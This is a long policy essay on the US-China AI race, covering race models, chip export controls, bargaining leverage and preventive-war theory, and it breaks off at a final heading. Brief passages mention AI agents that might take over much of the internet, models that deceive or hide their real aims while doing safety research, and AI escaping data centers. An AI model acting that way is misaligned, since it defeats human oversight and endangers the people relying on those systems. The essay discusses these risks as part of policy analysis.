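A company that wants to use the American lead for safety work may have little lead of its own, because its closest rival may also be American. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the second team, whoever that is. Suppose one American company is a month ahead of another and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the Chinese company is delayed by six months, the leader still has only a month before the other American company catches up.

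Disaster becomes more likely as the number of close competitors grows. If enmity is at its maximum, and the most a team can gain from skill equals the most it can gain from skipping precautions, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show why slowing one distant competitor may achieve little.

On the other hand, American companies may mind losing to each other less than the two governments do. With a gap of 0.1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.5. But commercial rivalry can still be intense. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the companies as racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive is calling for restraint, is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several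 players who will use a risky technology against each other. They all end up with the same level of safety restrictions, even when some care more about catastrophe than others. If that is roughly true of AI companies, one that cares more about catastrophe can't be much more cautious than the rest.

A post on Continuations describes this as a coordination problem in which no laboratory can slow down alone without losing its position, but all would benefit from slowing down together because their customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do. Competition law limits agreements among rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. His second essay, reviewed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent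 full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

A longer lead over China could help safety work indirectly. Opponents of binding rules often say the rules would let China overtake the US, which is harder to argue when China is 13 months behind than when it is seven. But they may not change their minds. Astral Codex Ten points out that David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI when the essay appeared, opposed safety regulation because of the race with China while also working to loosen the chip controls.

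### When is a month of safety work worth most?

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, so studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If he is right, an extra month of safety work is more useful the closer the available models are to the dangerous ones, so the leading developer should keep its lead for now and use it to slow down later.

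Saving a lead for later is risky because a rival could wipe it out at once by stealing the leader's weights, and a government may not recognize the critical period until it is over. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. His estimate would put the start of the critical period between March and September 2027. If the restrictions of late 2026 do delay Moonshot's next flagship model until the middle of 2027, they might come just in time.

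AI systems that can do safety research are another reason to wait. In Anthropic's experiment, AI agents outdid two human researchers. If similar agents tripled a safety team's output, the team would achieve as much in one month with them as in three months without them. The same agents also speed up making models more capable, so the gain is largest if the company holds back that work for the month and uses the agents for safety research.

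Relying heavily on this would be unwise, given the limits of that experiment. Agents can try hundreds of ideas quickly when a computer can score each one, but nobody has a reliable score for whether a model is hiding its real aims. If the agents doing the research might be untrustworthy, people have to check their work at human speed. Extra months are particularly useful for that kind of work because adding more agents can't easily speed it up.

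More safety research can raise the overall risk if it makes AI only somewhat safer. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is fairly low, neither state deploys the most powerful version of its AI while one is behind if each deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If research cuts that chance to 16 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further improvements make the race safer. Time for safety work is therefore most useful if the leader also commits to a safety standard it must meet before deployment, so that a partial improvement doesn't just lead it to deploy.

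### Is time won by hostile means worth less?

If a state delays its rival's program by attacking or restricting it, the time gained may be less useful for safety work than time gained by agreement. The rival may move its work into secret facilities under military control, where safety gets less attention and outsiders can't check it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. If two countries would otherwise have shared what they learned about controlling AI, the world could lose more safety knowledge than it gains from a six-month delay.

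The secrecy part of this objection looks weak so far for export controls. After four years of controls, Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their best models, and American and British government institutes have tested some of them. The controls may even encourage openness, since a company with too few chips to serve customers abroad can still win users by letting them run the model themselves. The technology for enforcing controls could also help a future agreement. Astral Codex Ten notes that chips that report their location would make smuggling harder and also let governments monitor a pause. But this works only for chips whose makers cooperate, and China would be harder to monitor if it made all its own chips.

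The controls probably make joint safety measures harder. The Cairo Review argues that the aggressive American approach is upending progress toward a global framework for AI safety. For example, according to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan in Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. The suspicion is understandable because Amodei does favor such barriers, but it makes a genuine safety proposal easy to dismiss. Cooperation is still possible, though. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents that same month.

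The size of the lead can also affect cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. A government that keeps widening its lead could therefore make such a pact impossible.

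The objection is much stronger against sabotage. A company that fears sabotage has good reason to scatter its data centers, hide its results and keep foreigners away from its systems, much as Iraq dispersed and disguised its nuclear facilities after Osirak. Outside evaluators with an employee's access would look like spies. Sabotage can also damage safety directly. If an attacker corrupts a training run without stopping it, the resulting model may behave unpredictably, and engineers who suspect foreign interference may blame it for early signs of a model going wrong by itself.

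Some of the rival's precautions would help everyone. Better security at a data center keeps thieves out and makes it harder for an AI system to escape. Secrecy can also reduce risk, at least in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But a state that has just suffered an attack is likely to assume the worst about its rival, a mistake Trager associates with taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

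Secrecy also makes it harder for the leader to use its lead for safety work. In the example at the start, a 13-month lead with 3 months in reserve left 10 months for safety. If sabotage produced 6 of those 13 months but led the rival to hide its program, a careful leader might want 7 months in reserve, leaving 6 for safety. The 6-month delay would then have added 2 months of safety work. The United States can now estimate its lead over China fairly well because Chinese companies release their models, and it would lose much of that information if sabotage persuaded them to stop releasing them.

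## Does a delay give bargaining leverage?

A government that can delay a rival's AI program can bargain by offering to end the delay. The United States, for example, might relax its chip controls if China allows inspections of its largest training runs or makes a concession unrelated to AI. But once the United States lifts a control, that control no longer slows China down. Counting both the full value of the concession and the full delay the control would have caused therefore overstates what the control is worth.

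### Threats, offers and a stronger position

A government can gain leverage by threatening to impose a measure, by offering to lift one, or by holding a lead, which strengthens its position in any talks.

A country that makes a successful threat gives up little, because it doesn't have to carry the threat out. For the threat to work, the rival must believe that the measure will follow if it refuses and won't follow if it complies. If China expects tighter chip controls whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to avoid them. The rival must also dislike the measure more than the concession. According to Phenomenal World, the US State Department announced during the 2025 trade talks that it would cancel Chinese students' visas, then quickly dropped the idea because officials saw it wouldn't affect the negotiations.

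An offer to lift a measure works only if the rival still wants what the measure withholds. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under license, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is trying to build its own chips and is probably many years behind. If so, Beijing will put up with worse chips for a long time to avoid depending on American licenses, and Washington can't get much in return for allowing more H200 sales. Washington might get more by offering a better chip. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Singh, says that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to import.

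A lead gives a country leverage even if it makes no particular threat or offer. A country that would do well enough without a deal can turn down a bad one, and it can let talks drag on longer with a lead of 13 months than with a lead of 7. But a lead gives leverage only if the rival cares about being behind, and China may not care much if it mainly wants to put existing AI to use. A very large lead can also make a deal harder to reach, because the weaker side must then trust a government that it may soon be unable to resist.

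In each case, the rival needs to believe that the pressure will stop once it complies. An American president can't easily promise this. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Democrats are signaling they will push for strict chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump has two years left in office. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, says in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing recognizes that American agencies have "different practices". He offered this as a reason for patience, but it is also a reason to doubt that a deal with one part of the government would bind the others.

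### Leverage that wastes away

Suppose a chip control will stop mattering in 24 months, when Chinese factories can make an equivalent chip. If the United States lifts the control today, China gets such chips at most 24 months sooner than otherwise. If the United States waits 18 months, it can offer at most 6 months of earlier access.

The value can fall faster than that, because a rival usually finds substitutes gradually. If the control's effect fades steadily over the two years, then after 18 months it has a quarter of its effect and a quarter of its time left, so it is worth about a sixteenth of its original value. But if AI is speeding up AI research, a month's supply of chips may be worth more later than it is now.

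| Share of the control's original value left | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full effect until month 24 | 50% | 25% |
| Effect fades steadily | 25% | 6% |
| Full effect, but access doubles in value every six months | 80% | 53% |

In the first two cases, the holder should trade early. In the last case, it has some reason to wait, but selling the chips would also be most dangerous then.

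The rival's reason to wait is less obvious, because it goes without the chips in the meantime. Suppose each month of access is worth 1 unit to China, for a total of 24, and the United States asks for a concession that would set China back 18. Accepting at once leaves China 6 units better off. A year later, access is worth only 12, but the United States also has less to lose by lifting the control and might settle for a concession of 4, which would leave China 8 better off. Waiting is better for China in this case because the concession shrinks by 14, more than the 12 units of access it gives up. If the United States insisted on a concession of 9, China would gain only 3 and should have accepted the first offer.

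A rival has more reason to wait if it expects the country imposing the delay to give in for little in return. American policy has encouraged that expectation. Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself within months, so China would have regretted making a concession in May to end the ban. Trump has also been open about the limits of the controls. In WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he says he wants to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

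A government can replace lost leverage by restricting something new, as Washington did with its November 2026 rule on overseas data centers. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented computing abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling, so Washington now has more to offer than it did in October. But each new control makes it harder for China to believe that a concession would be the last one.

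### Chips that nobody can recall

The United States can reimpose a control it has lifted, but it can't recall chips that have reached China. If it ships 100,000 chips at once in return for a promise, China can break the promise and keep them all. If it instead ships 12,500 every quarter for two years and China breaks the promise after the second shipment, China keeps only 25,000. Once the last shipment arrives, the United States has nothing left to withhold under the deal, so the deal would need to continue for as long as the promise mattered, with newer chips replacing the old ones.

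The freedom to reimpose a control protects the United States but makes its offer less attractive. Chinese companies would have good reason to stockpile chips while they could and to keep developing substitutes. U.S. leverage could therefore keep shrinking even while sales were allowed.

Rented computing power is easier to take back than chips that have been sold. Under the November rule, a foreign data center needs American authorization if it starts using covered chips to serve restricted Chinese customers, even if it installed the chips earlier, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). US officials decide applications case by case, so they could in principle grant access as part of a deal and later refuse to renew it. A government that wanted leverage over China would do better to license rented computing power than to sell chips,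 although Chinese companies would value access less if they could lose it at short notice.

### What the two governments traded

Phenomenal World attributes the H20 reversal to lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to have none. American critics of the decision assumed that Washington wanted concessions in the coming trade talks. That is plausible, but the reversal didn't win much goodwill. In early October 2025, China announced sweeping new controls on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The later H200 decision brought the US government a quarter of the proceeds but didn't change China's behavior.

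In late October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, that exchanged tariff relief for a pause in some of China's mineral controls. Hindustan Times reports that those controls had helped pressure Washington into backing down in the trade war. It also reports that China first banned sales of some minerals to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for American chip controls. The chip controls had therefore given China a reason to develop its own leverage, and Washington then had to bargain for relief from it.

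Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. That September, the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The lead trade negotiators, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Because the same people handled AI and trade, they should have been able to exchange a concession on AI for one on chips or tariffs fairly easily.

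There is no public evidence that the United States and China tied their AI talks to chips or trade. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Xi's visit to Washington produced an extension of the truce, a Chinese promise to buy American coal, and a plan for lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods in each direction. The governments also announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage makes the AI talks conditional on chips or trade.

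The November events are harder to interpret. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centers. China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that the rule departed from what the leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The summit went ahead anyway. On November 24, China extended its pause on the minerals ban by two months, and a Chinese airline announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

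Hindustan Times found no evidence that the extension and the Boeing order were a reward for Trump's help in returning Huang to the top of Nvidia after a brief absence. Huang favors selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told the newspaper that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, though it may have announced it early to send Trump a message. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a quarrel, since he faces a major leadership congress in 2027.

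The two governments have kept most of these concessions short. The truce runs to January 10, 2027, and the minerals pause to January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has suspended some restrictions on the United States without giving up its system of export controls. Washington has also kept up pressure. In late November it announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. By early December it was accusing China of failing to ease rare earth supplies as promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the two sides can't agree on whether China has kept a promise about metal shipments, a dispute over a promise about training runs would probably be much harder to settle.

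### What the United States got on AI

The United States has a dialogue, an incident channel and some statements of principle. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump announced the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The governments planned another round of the AI dialogue for November 27.

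The military agreement sounds the most substantial of these, but it is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. China's account says that AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The agreement also isn't entirely new, since President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

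None of this limits the size of the models China may train or lets foreigners inspect its data centers. An incident channel could still be valuable, for example if an AI system in one country attacked networks in the other and the victim had to decide whether the first country's government was responsible. But both countries benefit from such a channel, so it isn't good evidence that either forced it on the other.

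Trump's position makes it harder to judge how much leverage the chip controls gave him. At the September summit he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A government that doesn't want limits on its own AI is unlikely to press hard for limits on China's. That may partly explain why the United States got little on AI, and a president who wanted inspections might get more from the same controls.

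### Do controls bring a rival to the table?

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's report that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", so it has a strong reason to preserve its relationship with Trump. Beijing's restraint in November fits this. China would have had less reason to protest if the controls did no harm, and it could have let the minerals ban return if it had given up on talks. But her argument is mainly about controls that China still hopes to prevent, and controls it already expects to live with for years give it less reason to talk.

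The opposing argument is that controls lead China to see talks as a trap. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, calls the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but doesn't expect it to change America's basic decision to compete with China. He warns against "excessive illusions" about summits. A Chinese official who thinks this way would see the November rule as confirmation, since cooperation in September had not prevented it. Any concession might then only leave China weaker when the next controls arrived.

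So far, the chip controls don't seem to have stopped China from negotiating or to have won any major concession from it. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says in Hindustan Times that Beijing is keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". If that is right, China can discuss AI safety and keep buying aircraft without accepting the controls or offering anything to have them removed. The belief that talks are a trap might matter more if the United States asked China for a concession that would be hard to reverse.

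Shared fear may explain the AI talks better than leverage does. The September announcement came after weeks of growing public calls for stricter AI regulation and a summer of serious incidents at American companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, but both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of a first strike to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong aims. The finding about repeated encounters is somewhat surprising, because meeting again usually lets players punish cheating, so it may depend heavily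 on Root's other assumptions.

### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

A leader could also offer some of its discoveries in return for restraint, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager model. Both sides save the effort of making the same discoveries twice, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, it would eventually have no reason to keep paying. Suppose China is 7 months behind, and its threat to race worries the United States only while the gap is under a year. If China stops racing and its lag grows by 4 months a year, it will be 11 months behind after one year and 15 after two. The United States pays at the start and after the first year, then stops because China can no longer catch up. China can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal if two payments are worth less to it than its chance of winning the race. A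 single large payment doesn't help, because China could take the money and keep racing.

Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough that it could start racing again, with a chance of winning, if the leader stopped sharing. This gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. Neither has to rely on the other's good intentions or on a court. Stafford and Trager also find that such a pact can work when each side has only an imperfect view of what the other is doing.

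How the size of the gap affects bargaining depends on what the laggard could gain from AI short of the final breakthrough. If those gains are small, a laggard that is far behind has little reason to race, and the leader can persuade it to stay out. If those gains are larger and being first is also very valuable, the leader prefers a deal to a race only when the laggard is close enough. In some cases a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, because a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is very far behind can't make the leader share.

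China already gets many smaller benefits from AI, and both governments appear to put a high value on leading. If that puts them in the second case, a further delay could make a deal less likely by removing America's reason to offer one. Nobody can say how many months would be too many, because the model measures the gap in units of knowledge that haven't been converted into months.

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. If the United States shared everything more than six months old, China could gain very little, since it is only about six months behind and learns a good deal from American models for free. The offer would be worth more if American companies first stopped this copying. Better security and limits on distillation could therefore both delay China and give the United States something to trade, provided it was willing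 to make the trade.

The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear energy if they forgo nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, and only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was one important reason that countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without them, though they acknowledge that American alliances also mattered and that critics blame the help for spreading weapons technology. That criticism is more serious for AI because a method for training a better medical model may also help train a more dangerous model, whereas making a bomb takes much more than a power reactor. The leader might therefore struggle to find discoveries that are both valuable and safe to share.

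## Does slowing a rival remove the motive for preventive war or postpone it?

Slowing a rival can remove the motive for preventive war if it spreads the shift of power over enough time. If it only delays the shift, the state that expects to lose power will have the same reason to attack just before the shift as it has now. This follows from a simple model that political scientists use to explain why states fight when both would do better to make a deal.

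### Why costly war should be avoidable

War takes lives and money, so two governments would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the central puzzle about war is why governments fight anyway. Expecting to gain more than it loses doesn't explain why a government fights, because it would do better still with a deal that gave it the same gains without the losses.

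Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 unit in each period, such as influence over a region. Each values a unit next period at 0.9 today, a unit two periods away at 0.81, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight a war, each loses 1 unit and the winner keeps the prize for good. If the first state has a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth 10 × 0.7 − 1 = 6 to it and 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 to the other. Together they get 8 from war and 10 from peace, so any peaceful split that gives the first state between 6 and 8 is at least as good as war for both. These numbers, and the ones built on them below, are illustrative.

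Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has an incentive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, where governments can't settle on a deal because at least one of them would have reason to break it later. He is less persuaded that wars happen because some prizes can't be divided, since governments can usually add something else to the deal.

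### How a shift of power can rule out every deal

Now suppose the first state's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.4 next period. The rising state could then get 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it will not accept a deal worth less than 5. The most it can offer the declining state today is the whole prize for this period, worth 1, and half the prize in every later period, worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That totals 5.5, but the declining state can get 6 by fighting now, so it attacks.

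Both states would prefer a binding promise that gave the declining state 70 percent of the prize forever, but the commitment problem rules it out. In Fearon's account, this can lead to war even though the two states agree about their relative strength. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914. The growth of Russia's army alarmed German leaders. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack while it was weaker, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there whatever it had promised. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the First World War by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

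The speed at which the declining state's chance of winning falls matters because the rising state can always wait and fight later. If that chance is p after N periods, fighting then is worth 0.9^N × (10(1 − p) − 1) to the rising state today. Any peaceful deal has to give the rising state at least the largest of these values over all N, which leaves the declining state at most 10 minus that amount.

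If the fall takes two equal steps, to 0.55 and then 0.4, the largest value is 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so peace is worth at most 5.95 to the declining state, and it still attacks. With three steps, the largest value is about 3.64, peace is worth up to 6.36, and a deal becomes possible. Under such a deal, the declining state could have the whole prize for three periods and half of it afterwards.

| How the chance of winning falls | Most that peace can give | War now | Result |
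|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.4 in one step | 5.5 | 6 | War |
| 0.7 to 0.4 in two steps | 5.95 | 6 | War |
| 0.7 to 0.4 in three steps | 6.36 | 6 | Peace possible |
| 0.7 to 0.2 in five steps | 5.87 | 6 | War |

In the last row, power falls at the same rate as in the third, 0.1 a period, but for longer. Krainin (2017) makes the general point that slow but persistent shifts can cause war, sometimes after a delay. The two-step fall also shows this. If the declining state's power fell from 0.7 to 0.55 and stopped there, peace could give it 6.85, and it would have no reason to attack. A fall from 0.55 to 0.4 would also be safe by itself. The prospect of both falls together causes the war, so a government can't judge the danger from the size of the next step.

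The three-step figure is also the best case for peace, because it assumes that the rising state asks only for what it could get by fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and takes everything the declining state will tolerate. For a shift in one step, he finds that war follows if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor and c is the declining state's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.01. Under these terms, the fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4 must be spread over at least seven equal steps for peace to be possible.

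### What happens if the shift is only put off

Suppose a measure holds the declining state's chance of winning at 0.7 for several periods, then lets it drop to 0.4 all at once. The declining state has no need to hurry its attack, because its odds will be just as good next period. If it takes 70 percent of the prize now and fights a period later, it gets 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1, and the rising state gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. Both do slightly better than by fighting today.

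The same is true in each period until the last one before the drop, when peace is again worth at most 5.5 and war is worth 6. Postponement adds some years of peace, which are valuable in themselves. The motive for war then returns in full unless something has changed in the meantime, such as the arrival of a new government, a workable system of inspections, or evidence that the technology matters less than people feared.

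Postponement can be worse than doing nothing. Without the control, a shift in power spread over three periods allows a peaceful deal. But if a control blocks the shift completely for three periods and then fails all at once, the whole shift happens in one step, which rules out a peaceful deal.

### Which AI measures spread a shift?

A chip control that lastingly slows a rival's progress spreads the shift in power over more time. If it holds the rival to two-thirds of its previous pace, a shift that would have taken two years takes three. In the example, that is slow enough to make peace possible if each period is a year.

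Much depends on how the control ends. Chinese chipmakers that improve a little each year would wear it down gradually. A sudden American decision to sell its best chips without limit would let China do several years of catching up in a much shorter time. Controls on chipmaking equipment look better in this respect than a ban on finished chips, because a country can't quickly turn new equipment into a large supply of good chips.

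One-off sabotage only postpones the shift in power, because the rival then resumes at its old pace. A long campaign could spread the shift over a longer period, but only if the attacker could keep it up.

A country that steals the weights of the best American model, and has the chips to run it, can go from seven months behind to level almost at once. Because guarding the weights prevents this sudden shift, it may reduce the motive for war more than we would expect from such a short delay.

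These judgments assume that the worried state is a leader whose rival is catching up. If AGI would instead put the United States far ahead, China is the declining state, and slowing its AI program makes it decline faster. The same chip control could then reassure the United States while alarming China. The United States could make the shift in power more gradual only by slowing its own program. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength if that saves it from attack. In the older European balance of power, a state that acquired territory sometimes let its rivals acquire some as well.

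### Can sanctions take the place of war?

Some political scientists argue that measures like these prevent wars. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, model sanctions as a form of military containment and find that they can smooth a shift of power that would otherwise lead to war. Sanctions should therefore be judged against what would have happened without them, which people often fail to do. A government imposes sanctions because it expects its position to get worse, so its position may well get worse even if they work.

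This is a fair defense of the chip controls against critics who point to Chinese progress since 2022. It also makes the claim hard to test, because if there is no war, supporters can credit the controls even though there might have been no war without them.

In the model, sanctions hurt both economies but shift military power toward the state that imposes them. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, moderate sanctions lowered the chance of war, weak ones hardly changed the balance of power, and excessive ones could lead the target to arm quickly or attack before the sanctions took effect. Excessive sanctions put the target in decline, which gives it its own motive for preventive war.

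One of McCormack and Pascoe's cases is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran depended on Western spare parts, and by the end of the war only 12 of its original 500 helicopters could fly. It received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. The sanctions weakened Iran's forces, though some of the helicopters must have been lost in battle. The case is weaker evidence that sanctions of the right severity keep the target from attacking, because Iran was already fighting Iraq and had little capacity to fight the United States as well.

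*Hassling* (Schram 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about low-level military operations, arguing that they can avert a preventive war by weakening a rising state, and that both sides can be better off as a result. Its cases are Israel's Operation Outside the Box in 2007, which destroyed a reactor in Syria; American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003; and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The operations against Iraq ended in an American invasion, and those in Ukraine led to a full-scale Russian invasion in 2022, after the article appeared. In both cases, the operations may have helped postpone the larger war, but they did not prevent it.

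Being better at such operations may also be less useful than it seems. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram considers a rising state that doesn't know how well its rival can interfere with its program, and finds that a greater ability to interfere can provoke responses that make matters worse. This could happen because a government with good covert options has less need to go to war, so its rival may take more risks with its program than it would if the government had to choose between war and acceptance. American cyber capabilities are largely secret, so China has to guess how well the United States could interfere with its program.

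Sanctions can also make war less costly, since countries that trade less have less trade to lose. *Can sanctions deter wars* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) uses an economic model to study Ukraine's decoupling from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It finds that the decoupling reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to a war but made war more likely. In the worked example, if a control spreads the shift over three periods but also cuts each side's cost of war from 1 to 0.75, war is worth 6.25 to the declining state and peace at most 6.17, so it attacks after all. Chip controls affect a small part of trade between the United States and China, so this effect should be small unless they lead to a much wider break in trade.

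### When holding a rival back costs more than war

Even measures that work can become too expensive to continue. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, points out that states at peace spend money on arms, impose sanctions and lose trade, costs that most bargaining models leave out. If these costs exceed the cost of war, no division of what remains gives both sides as much as they would expect from fighting. In the example, war costs the two states a combined 2 units. Measures with a combined cost of 0.2 units a period, forever, also add up to 2. If the measures cost more than that, war costs less than peace, even if the balance of power never changes.

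Coe's view in one respect favors a policy of delay. He regards war, sanctions and arms races as partial substitutes, and thinks a commitment problem leads to war only if the other responses are too weak or too costly. He applies this to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, using a model where one state tries to keep another from getting nuclear weapons. Under the assumptions he considers realistic for that case, war happens if and only if containment costs more than war.

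That model assumes that containment holds down the target's chance of success indefinitely, even as the target learns. Coe defends this assumption partly by pointing to inspectors, who could periodically check the program and reveal its progress. Neither the assumption nor this defense carries over well to AI, because Chinese AI companies learn from every model they build and no foreign inspectors visit them. The controls on China may therefore lose their effect long before they become too expensive to sustain.

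In the model, an American victory also ends the need for containment. That was a plausible hope for a small country that the United States could occupy. China, however, would probably be able to rebuild after a war, and the United States would then have to pay for both the war and more containment. Coe counts any costs of peace that remain after a war as part of the cost of the war. On that basis, the expense of chip controls is a poor reason to expect war with China, since even very large losses in chip sales are small compared with the cost of a war. The danger is that leaders might badly underestimate that cost.

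### Hidden programs and mistaken attacks

So far, both states have known exactly how the balance of power will change. In a 2014 article discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examine shifts caused by programs the other side can't observe clearly.

In the example, before any shift, the weaker state gets between 2 and 4 from a peaceful deal. If it openly starts a program that would shift power in one step, its rival attacks and the weaker state gets 2, so it gains nothing from an open program. It might gain from a secret one, so the rival has to wonder whether one exists. Suppose the rival expects 7 from peace if there is no program and 5.5 if there is. It will attack if it thinks the chance of a program is above two-thirds. If its estimates are accurate, almost one in three attacks made just above that level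 of suspicion will hit a country that had no program.

Large data centers make an AI program relatively easy to observe, at least until its owners have a reason to hide it. Sabotage gives them that reason, so it is a particularly bad way to deal with the motive for preventive war. It leaves the coming shift in power as large as before and makes mistakes about it more likely.

Progress can also be unpredictable, even to the people making it. Coe's dissertation includes a model, written with Muhammet Bas, in which one state works on nuclear weapons while another sees its progress imperfectly. Surprise breakthroughs, repeated crises and mistaken preventive wars can all occur in the model. Much depends on luck, including when the program advances and when the other state finds out. Some agreements fail because the state with the program expects better terms once it has made more progress. Nobody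 knows when the last safe moment to attack will be, so a nervous government might attack years too early and a calmer one might not notice the danger until it was too late.

Mild restrictions may reduce a different uncertainty, about the rising state's intentions. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment can make a rising state's cooperative gestures more believable. This makes sense if a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly when it will face some restrictions either way. A government that accepts outside testing of its AI models while chip controls remain in place gives better evidence of good faith than one that accepts testing only to get the controls removed. But the restrictions would have to stay limited, or even a friendly state might stop cooperating.

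### Nuclear weapons, thresholds and wars that settle nothing

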